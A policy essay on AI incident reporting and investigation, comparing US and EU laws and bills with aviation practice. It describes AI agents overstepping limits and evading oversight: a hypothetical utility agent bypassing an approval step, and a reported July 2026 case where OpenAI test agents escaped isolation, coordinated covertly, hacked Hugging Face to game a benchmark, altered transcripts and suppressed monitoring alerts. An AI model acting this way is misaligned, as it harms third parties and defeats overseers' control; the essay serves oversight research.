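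California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if it causes death or injury. Sidhu and colleagues point out that no harm is required when a model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

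New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version defined incidents in terms of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion of damage, but also covered certain events that showed an increased risk of that harm. The final version uses California's definition, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to report incidents. The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It uses California's definition of an incident but removes the requirement that a stolen or uncontrolled model must have hurt somebody. A developer would have to report an incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe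 one had occurred, and could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to do so. The public could use the same confidential channel, but the department would have to review only the developers' reports.

Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would let the Commerce Department choose which models to cover. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have seven days to report incidents, and the department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours. Reportable events would include models trying to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, according to a summary from Capitol Releases. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran also sponsors, has its own reporting requirement.

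None of these bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that House committees had approved 11 AI bills but none had reached the floor. Sponsors also disagree about whether states should be able to set stricter rules. The FRONTIER Act would set a uniform national standard, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The rival SAFE AI Act, which three other members outlined on 19 November, also includes incident reporting but would let states go further. Sara Jacobs, one of the three, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

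### One near miss under each law

Suppose a software company builds a maintenance agent on a frontier developer's model and sells it to a water utility. The utility asks the agent to clear a list of old faults. To finish the job, the agent bypasses an approval step and sends a command that would cut off water to 40,000 homes. An engineer cancels the command within a minute, before anyone loses water.

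| Law or bill | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 | Report required here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to the national authority | 2, 10 or 15 days | Postponed in practice to December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a very capable general-purpose model, to the AI Office | Without undue delay | In force | No |
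| California SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | In force | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer, to the state | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developer, to the Commerce Department | 72 hours, or 24 hours to the police for imminent danger | Bill | Model developer, if this is "loss of control" |
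| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developer of a designated model, to the Commerce Department | 7 days | Bill | Model developer, probably |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large company offering the system, to the Department of Homeland Security | 15 days | Bill | Model developer, probably |

The EU's reporting duties do not apply because the agent did no harm. Even if it had cut off the water for a day, lawyers could argue over whether the disruption was "irreversible". In California and New York, a loss of control is reportable only if somebody is hurt. The clause on deception does not apply either, because the agent got around the utility's controls rather than the model developer's.

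The FRONTIER Act does not define loss of control. A strict reader might say that the developer lost control as soon as the agent evaded the approval step, while the developer might reply that the utility could still stop the agent, and did. A regulator would have to settle which reading applies before it could expect developers to report consistently.

Another weakness of the American laws and bills is that they put the reporting duty on the model's developer, while the engineer who saw the near miss works for the utility. If the developer's contract with the utility has it store no data, the developer may never find out. Under the FRONTIER Act the engineer could report the event as a member of the public, but she would have no duty to do so, and the bill does not protect her job if her employer objects. An airline pilot who saw a near miss could report it to NASA the same day.

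### What public databases can and can't show

Companies rarely have to report AI failures, so most public knowledge of them comes from databases that volunteers and researchers maintain. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs another, which finds incidents by scanning news reports.

News coverage is a poor sample of failures. Journalists are more likely to cover a chatbot that insults a customer than an agent that pays the wrong supplier, and they seldom hear of mistakes caught in time. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, think media reports probably capture only a small fraction of incidents. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, add that few of the main contributors to the AI Incident Database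 come from industry.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, built a more specialised collection. They searched 17 kinds of sources, including security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records from 2022 to September 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation. They also recorded whether the agent itself acted, what triggered the event, and whether anybody was harmed. They classify the July 2025 case in which an agent on the coding platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database as real harm. They classify EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as only a demonstration because nobody documented a customer who lost data.

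In 336 records, a system built on generative AI took the action itself, and 81 of these, or 24 percent, involved real harm. That share depends mostly on who publishes, so it doesn't show how often agent failures hurt someone. One security researcher's website is the main source for 75 of the records, none of which involved real harm. Without those 75, the share rises to 31 percent, and without the ten largest sources, to 40 percent. The registry also can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many times agents ran without trouble.

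The gaps in the registry are revealing:

| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Observed attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that a researcher reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Only five of the 92 failures without an attacker were near misses, causing no harm. Near misses far outnumber accidents in most industries, so agents have almost certainly had many more than five. The people who saw the others either did not recognise them as near misses or did not report them publicly. Security researchers, by contrast, publish hundreds of flaws that have caused no harm, because their field has long had procedures for disclosing flaws and gives researchers credit for doing so.

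The registry is still useful for checking whether safety tests resemble real failures. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, which has 1,054 test cases for agents. Every case involved an attacker, and together they covered only three of the registry's 12 categories of system that attackers or errors can affect. A developer whose agent passed all of them would learn very little about whether it might delete a database on its own.

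### Combining compulsory and confidential reporting

Several researchers want incidents to be reported through more than one channel. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes compulsory reports for specified incidents, voluntary reports for others, and a way for the public to report, all using common definitions. It found that relying on voluntary reports in healthcare had led to unreported incidents and data that could not be compared.

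Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine American industries and found that few systems try both to help people learn and to hold companies responsible. The two aims call for opposite designs, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer their mistakes, but a regulator that promises never to punish cannot deal with a company that ignores its duties. Wei and Heim suggest a separate system for each aim. The FAA, for example, has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, alongside its enforcement powers.

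Several channels can also supply reports and details that a single channel would miss. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that the FAA's systems captured 91 percent of collisions between airliners and wildlife. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff often added details to other people's reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38 percent of incidents. An AI incident system that collected only what developers' monitors detected would miss many incidents.

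Croxton and colleagues propose a voluntary hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards but does not enforce them, much as NASA does not discipline pilots. They estimate that the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. Only its staff would know who had made a report. Companies that let the hub share an anonymous version of their incidents would get fuller access to everyone else's. That access is a good incentive for companies that run many agents and want to learn what goes wrong elsewhere. It does less for a single worried employee, who needs protection more than access to incident data.

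The FRONTIER Act mixes the two aims. It would keep incident reports confidential within the Commerce Department, but state attorneys general could request them and could also sue developers for breaking the bill's rules. That is reasonable for serious incidents that companies must report, but for voluntary reports of near misses it would recreate the problem that led the FAA to hand its programme to NASA.

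### Objections to reporting

A broad duty to report could produce more reports than anyone can read, making serious warnings easy to miss. Each day, a company with 10,000 agent runs might have ten automatic halts, most of them false alarms. If 1,000 such companies reported every halt, they would send about 3.65 million reports a year, more than 36 times what NASA receives.

This is a good argument against reporting every halt, but not against reporting near misses. Mandatory reporting can cover a short list of events, such as an agent evading a control or taking an action that would have caused serious harm if nobody had stopped it. Companies can send totals for the rest. Reports should name the model and its version, so that the agency can treat 500 reports of one flaw as a single problem. NHTSA's 2025 amendment shows that a regulator can start with a broad reporting duty and narrow it once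 it knows which reports are useful.

Companies also worry about trade secrets. A full account of an incident may include a system prompt, details of a safeguard, or a customer's data, and publishing it could help competitors or attackers. The regulator may need all of this, but other companies usually don't. TWA needed to be warned that "cleared for the approach" did not make it safe to descend, and that warning contained none of United's secrets. But redaction can go too far. Tesla has asked NHTSA to withhold its written descriptions of crashes as confidential business information, so outsiders can see where and when a crash occurred but not what happened. An agency could avoid this by writing the public summary itself, as NASA's analysts do.

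The fear of lawsuits is harder to deal with. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, says it makes companies reluctant to contribute reports. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains that an honest account of how a product caused harm is exactly what an opposing lawyer would look for. American courts can make companies hand over such documents. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar cases pending. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability.

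His advice is sensible for a single company, but it would still leave each company warning only its own staff, as airlines did in 1974. He also suggests that governments begin with security incidents, since companies are already used to sharing those. That would be easier politically, but if an agent cuts off a town's water without any attacker involved, that is not a security incident in the usual sense.

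A law could instead protect the report but not the facts in it. Under a 2022 American law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, nobody may use a company's report to the government as evidence in a lawsuit, but victims can still use the company's ordinary records to prove what happened. The same rule would suit AI incidents. For near misses, a legislature could go further and offer limited immunity from fines, as the FAA does, with exceptions for recklessness and concealment. Such immunity does little harm when nobody has been hurt, because no victim loses compensation.

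## Investigating an incident

People who report an incident can usually describe what went wrong but often don't know why. Finding the cause takes an investigator with time, expertise and access to the evidence. In aviation, the international rules in Annex 13 set a standard procedure for investigating accidents. No such procedure existed for AI when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems in July 2026, and OpenAI largely decided what outside investigators could examine.

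### From the first call to the final report

Under Annex 13, the country where an aircraft crashes must open an investigation, although it may ask another country to run it. It must quickly notify the countries responsible for the aircraft's registration, airline, design and manufacture. Each may send a representative, who can bring advisers from the companies involved. The investigating country guards the wreckage, and the investigator in charge controls all the evidence, including the flight recorders.

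In the United States, an airline must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident. The NTSB sends a team and divides it into groups for subjects such as engines, structure and crew performance. With about 400 staff, it cannot have an expert on every aircraft, so it admits outside organisations as "parties". The FAA is always a party, and the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union typically are too. The parties' engineers and pilots work in the groups under NTSB supervision.

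The parties may not send lawyers or insurers, and they may not publish information about the investigation without permission. In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from an inquiry into a fatal crash because the company had released such information, though Tesla said it had already withdrawn.

The parties help gather facts, but the NTSB does the analysis without them. They can check the factual reports for errors and submit their own written views on the cause. NTSB staff then draft a report, which the board's members debate and vote on in public. The NTSB also publishes interview transcripts, test results and other evidence, so outsiders can judge whether the evidence supports its conclusions.

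The risk in this arrangement is that the companies that know most about an aircraft may also face lawsuits over it. RAND, a research organisation, warned of this in a 1999 review for the NTSB and suggested using more independent experts. The NTSB still relies on parties, presumably because nobody else knows the equipment as well.

In an international investigation, the other countries involved normally get 60 days to comment on the draft report. The investigating country must either change the draft or, if asked, attach the comments. When Ethiopia published its final report on the second 737 MAX crash, the NTSB thought it contained too little about how the crew had responded. The report did not include the latest version of the NTSB's comments, so the NTSB published them itself.

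Annex 13 calls for a preliminary report within 30 days and a public final report within a year if possible. If the final report takes longer, the investigating country should issue a public update on each anniversary of the accident.

### Legal powers and blame

The NTSB can enter premises, inspect equipment and records, and issue subpoenas that a court will enforce, so it does not depend on a company's goodwill. Its investigations normally take priority over those of other federal agencies, but if the attorney general finds signs of a deliberate crime, the FBI takes the lead.

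Annex 13 makes preventing accidents the sole purpose of an investigation and keeps blame and liability out of it. American law supports this by barring the NTSB's final reports from civil suits for damages. Lawyers may still use the factual reports that its staff write during an investigation. In a case about the Alaska Airlines door panel, for example, a passenger's lawyer could use those reports to prove that the bolts were missing, but could not tell the jury what the NTSB concluded about the cause.

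The separation does not protect anyone from prosecution, because police can run their own inquiry at the same time. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, investigators and police both examined her death.

### The Tempe crash

Herzberg was walking her bicycle across a wide road. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data:

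| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The software detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | It reclassified her several times, as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It calculated that steering would no longer work, and began a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and started to slow the car |
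| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

Uber programmed the one-second wait because the software often detected dangers that did not exist, and the company did not want the car to brake hard for all of them. When the wait began, the car was travelling at just over 40 mph, about 22 metres from Herzberg. Braking at once at 7 metres per second squared, the most that Uber's software allowed, would have cut the speed at impact to roughly 17 mph, a speed most pedestrians survive.

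Volvo's automatic braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber disabled it whenever its self-driving software was in control so that the two systems would not interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its braking system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. Video from inside the car showed that she had looked away from the road for about a third of the drive and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

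The NTSB also examined why Uber had not noticed that its operator was distracted. In late 2017 the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Its cameras filmed the operators, but managers seldom watched the video. People who monitor a reliable machine for hours tend to stop paying attention, and Uber had done little to counter this. Its self-driving division had no safety manager or formal safety plan. Arizona allowed the tests without reviewing how the company would keep them safe.

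Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB's report, which took 20 months, covered much higher levels of the company than the criminal case did.

### One cause or many

Congress requires the NTSB to determine an accident's "probable cause". In Tempe, this was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The board listed Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight. The full statement is a fair summary, but someone who read only the first part might think Uber just needed a better operator. Australian investigators avoid this problem by listing contributing factors without naming a single cause.

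The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. An accident happens when the holes in the slices line up. Some holes are mistakes by people at the scene, which Reason called active failures. Others are weaknesses that designers or managers created long before the accident, which he called latent conditions. The operator's distraction was an active failure, while the one-second wait and the unwatched video were latent conditions.

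Reason's model is easy to grasp and encourages investigators to look beyond the last person who could have prevented the accident. But it can make defences look more independent than they are. In Tempe, the defences weakened one another. Uber could accept delayed braking because it had an operator to step in, and the operator had less reason to watch because the software nearly always worked.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method that looks for such connections, called Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST). Investigators first define the loss and what should have prevented it. They then map who or what was in control at each level, from the machine up to the regulator, and what information each controller received. For every controller, they ask what it did and why that seemed reasonable at the time. Finally, they look for problems that affected several levels, such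 as poor communication, and propose changes. A very short version for Tempe might look like this:

| Controller | What it had to control | Why control failed |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | The car's speed and path | It kept losing track of Herzberg's movement |
| Operator | The software | It rarely needed help, and its alert came too late |
| Uber's managers | The operators | They seldom watched the video |
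| Arizona | Uber's tests | It did not review the company's safety plans |

Replacing the operator would have corrected only part of one row. But CAST takes more time than naming a probable cause, and investigators have to decide where to stop, since they could always add another level above Arizona. Studies that compare methods like these mostly count how many factors each one finds, which doesn't prove that any of them prevents more accidents.

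CAST is practical for incidents involving AI agents because investigators can still find out who had the chance to stop the model and what those people knew, even though they often can't explain exactly why it acted as it did.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the platform's production systems.

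Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

The company had missed earlier signs of trouble. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August describes several:

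| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were still exchanging messages in June |
| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system | OpenAI took the system offline, added protections and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
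| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity | OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers the next day |

OpenAI acknowledged that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. In CAST terms, they were controllers who lacked information that others in the company already had. Knight Capital had a similar failure when its warning emails went unread.

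OpenAI's report is valuable because only the company could have described these decisions in detail so soon, but it is the company's account of its own mistakes. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, but its Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review, as Fortune (2026) reported. Forlini points out that the published report omits the prompt OpenAI gave the agents, and that Hugging Face's account of the attack contains more technical evidence.

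### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI also invited three outsiders to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at its offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to the test. Most seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be scored, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. These findings changed the public understanding of the attack, which Hugging Face and others had described as an attempt to steal the answers. Many agents wrote in their reasoning traces that the attack was outside their task. The investigators found between three and six that considered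 alerting a person, but none that tried to.

The investigators could not read all the evidence themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was just one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript. Reading all 1,300 would take 65,000 hours, or almost 11 years of full-time work for three people.

The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The same model had powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators saw no evidence that the analysis agents had lied, but weren't confident that they would have noticed a lie.

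Future investigators could reduce this risk by using models from several developers and checking a random sample of the findings by hand. If they checked 60 findings and all were correct, they could be about 95 percent confident that the error rate was below 5 percent. Checking findings would not reveal what the models had missed, so investigators would also need to read some transcripts in which the models had found nothing.

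The evidence improved with each visit. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. After they noted the gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. They traced a random sample of messages to their senders and estimated that the agents in this larger set accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. They also had to allow for small-scale alterations that agents had made to some transcripts.

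### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Most were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. One of the seven, which OpenAI had asked to add, was whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned corrections were adequate.

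These terms differ from Annex 13 on almost every point:

| | Annex 13 | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the investigation | The country where the accident happened | OpenAI, by agreement with the investigators |
| Scope | The investigating authority decides | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed the questions |
| Evidence | The investigator controls it | OpenAI supplied it on request |
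| Testing the equipment | The investigator can order examinations and tests | The investigators could not run the main model |
| The company's role | Technical adviser | Host and supplier of the data, interviews and computing |
| Changes to the draft | Countries comment, and the investigator decides | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and also suggested edits |
| Organisational causes and remedies | Included | Excluded |
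| Legal protection for sensitive evidence | Required, with exceptions | None specific to the investigation |

The fourth row matters because the main model, an unreleased research prototype, powered about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the agents had done but could not rerun them to test an explanation, for example by giving the model solvable tasks to see whether it still tried to cheat.

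The seventh row shows why the report contains so little about the company. If the NTSB had accepted the same terms in Tempe, it could have studied the software and the operator's phone use, but not Uber's decision to put one person in each car. OpenAI's weak response to the warnings in May and June may have mattered as much as anything the agents did, and only OpenAI has published an investigation of that response.

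Critics concluded that the investigation was too small and too narrow, and some said it should not be called independent. Their most serious objection is that the investigators need OpenAI's goodwill to get access after the next incident. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

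They also said that the arrangement set an "excellent precedent". OpenAI gave them access while it was still investigating, showed them unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice to fill gaps. They took no payment apart from the computing credits. They were allowed to publish the terms of their access, and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report indicated.

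The report is good evidence of how the agents behaved, and it includes findings that OpenAI had little reason to want made public. But it cannot show whether OpenAI was careful enough. It also appeared only six weeks after the attack, when an NTSB investigation might have produced only a preliminary report. It would be more useful as the start of a longer inquiry than as a substitute for one.

### What a fuller investigation would need

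METR had described a much broader investigation before its staff went to OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to track incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it. It thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR had already documented 44 cases across major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

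The investigators would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or the original test environments, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data for similar episodes. For the most thorough investigations, METR recommends ablation experiments, in which researchers remove part of the training data and retrain the model to see whether its behaviour changes.

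The July incident shows why training matters to an investigation. According to OpenAI, the research model had trained while agents were already using an unauthorised message board. It may have learned to look for other agents and ask them for help. One OpenAI researcher offered another possible explanation, that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. An ablation experiment could help separate these explanations by retraining the model without the runs that used the message board, while keeping the approved collaboration. If the retrained model still sought out other agents, the message board was probably not the main cause.

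Such experiments are expensive, especially with a large model, and a developer may consider its training data its most valuable secret. Investigators could work on the developer's premises, as METR and Redwood did, and supervise its engineers as they run the experiments. The NTSB handles aircraft components in much the same way but, importantly, it decides which tests to run, not the manufacturer.

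### Proposals for a public investigator

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a federal body, modelled on the NTSB, to investigate serious AI incidents. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* summarises their proposal, under which the body could demand documents and testimony, would have staff able to examine AI systems, and could work with outside experts such as METR. In September they said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the July incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

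They also suggest limits to protect developers. The body could open an investigation only after defined events and would have to confine itself to the incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would take the lead so that a company did not face overlapping inquiries. A clear threshold for opening an investigation would also help the investigators, who could not study every agent failure in the depth that the July attack required.

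Others want the government to act under its existing powers. In *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, MacKenzie describes a letter from policy and research leaders asking the administration to open an independent investigation with help from outside auditors. This would be quicker than creating an agency, but the administration would have to find the experts and arrange their access after the evidence had begun to go stale.

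Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed giving an agency stronger powers. A developer would have to write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced model, which is a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody, and the developer would have to notify the agency within 24 hours. The agency could then examine the model and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

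This definition is useful because a developer would know which claims to watch before anything went wrong. If the developer had claimed that a model could not get past a certain control, the first agent to get past it would trigger a report. But Ortega's proposal covers models only after public release, so it would have missed the research model that led the July attack. Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use.

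The agency would both investigate incidents and order the remedies, which would create a conflict of interest like the one that led Congress to make the NTSB independent. If the agency ordered a safeguard that later contributed to an incident, it would have to investigate its own decision.

A state could start smaller. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lets companies test AI products under its supervision, with exemptions from certain rules. Michelle Sipics, a fellow at the Aspen Policy Academy, designed an investigation procedure for this programme. According to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*, state officials, developers and industry experts would look for causes together and emphasise prevention over enforcement. Participating companies would sign a pledge to publish the findings.

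Companies want the exemptions, so Utah could make preserving logs and cooperating with investigators a condition of taking part. The pledge would still not give the state the NTSB's powers, and the programme would not cover companies that never apply, including many developers of the models that participants use.

Federal officials have so far focused on disclosure. In October 2026, Anthropic revealed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a new White House task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process. Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for responding to incidents. These steps may bring more incidents to the government's attention,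 but they do not create an independent body to investigate them.

In November, members of Congress from both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Its value would depend partly on whether it could compel evidence or had to ask for it, as the earlier Cyber Safety Review Board did.

### Lawsuits and candour

Without a public safety investigator, state attorneys general have used their own powers. A coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI about the July attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November.

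California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and endangered people by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It wants a court to order changes, impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

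Some of California's evidence against OpenAI comes from the company's own disclosures. The state cited OpenAI's announcement in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and an OpenAI research report on how more capable models become harder to supervise (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other developers, already wary of lawsuits, may respond by publishing less and refusing access to groups such as METR.

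But even before the lawsuit, voluntary disclosure may have left out many incidents. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI told the state's investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI may have had reasons to omit some, for example because the consequences were minor or its inquiries were unfinished. But if the figures are right, the public knew about at most a third of the incidents until a state used its legal powers.

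A safety investigator with similar powers could obtain the facts without suing anyone. Staff would probably speak more freely if the law kept the investigator's interviews and conclusions out of court, as the 2022 law on cyberattacks does for companies' reports. The protection for NTSB reports would need adapting, because it applies to lawsuits for damages. California is asking for penalties and court-ordered changes, so a similar rule for AI might not cover its case.

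## Turning findings into changes

Safety investigators usually have no power to fix the causes they find. The NTSB cannot order the FAA to write a rule or Boeing to redesign a part. It can only recommend a change, keep asking for it and publish the replies. This limit protects the board's independence and lets it ask for what it thinks is safest. The FAA has to weigh the cost, so the two will sometimes disagree even when both do their jobs well.

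### How the NTSB follows up

The NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, a guide for recipients, asks for a reply within 90 days, or 30 if the recommendation is urgent. The reply should explain what the recipient has done or will do, and by when. Recipients may propose a different way to achieve the same result, and should send an update at least once a year until they finish. The board grades each reply, and anyone can look up the grades in a public database. The NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines more than a dozen, of which these matter most:

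| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient's plan would satisfy the recommendation |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees, offers an inadequate alternative or is too slow |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient has done what the board asked |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient still disagrees, and the board sees no point in arguing further |
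| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient has convinced the board, for example that the change would not work or might create other problems |

The last grade is useful because investigators can be right about a cause and wrong about the remedy.

The NTSB has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967 and closed 82 percent of them as acceptable, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. That is impressive for an agency that cannot compel anyone to act, but it is a crude measure. In the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009), the rate stays between 80.5 and 82.5 percent for 21 years, so it is probably cumulative, and a few bad years would hardly change it. It also counts a request to send pilots a leaflet the same as a request to re-equip every airliner.

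Recent aviation recommendations have done less well so far. *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations Through Content and Sentiment* (Roggow, 2025) covers all 187 recommendations the board issued from 2015 to 2019, most of them to the FAA. By January 2025, recipients had completed 80 (43 percent) to the board's satisfaction, the board had closed 29 as unacceptable, and 69 were still open. Even if recipients complete all 69, the share would reach only 80 percent.

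Changes also take a long time. A third of the recommendations the board had closed took more than 1,766 days, or nearly five years, to close. The FAA can act much faster when a danger is obvious. In 2018 the NTSB asked it to stop open-door passenger flights that used harnesses people could not quickly release, and the FAA did so in three days. But the board has repeated its request for flight data recorders on charter and commuter aircraft five times, and Roggow found that recommendation still open with an unacceptable response.

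The Lawrence Journal-World's *Transportation safety board urges changes but can’t require them* gives three common reasons for delays in adopting the board's recommendations: money, a lack of political will, and remedies that aren't possible with existing technology. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, 197 recommendations were still open at the end of 2025 after unacceptable responses from federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard, including 60 from the FAA.

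### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was flying a published route that passed close to the approach to one runway.

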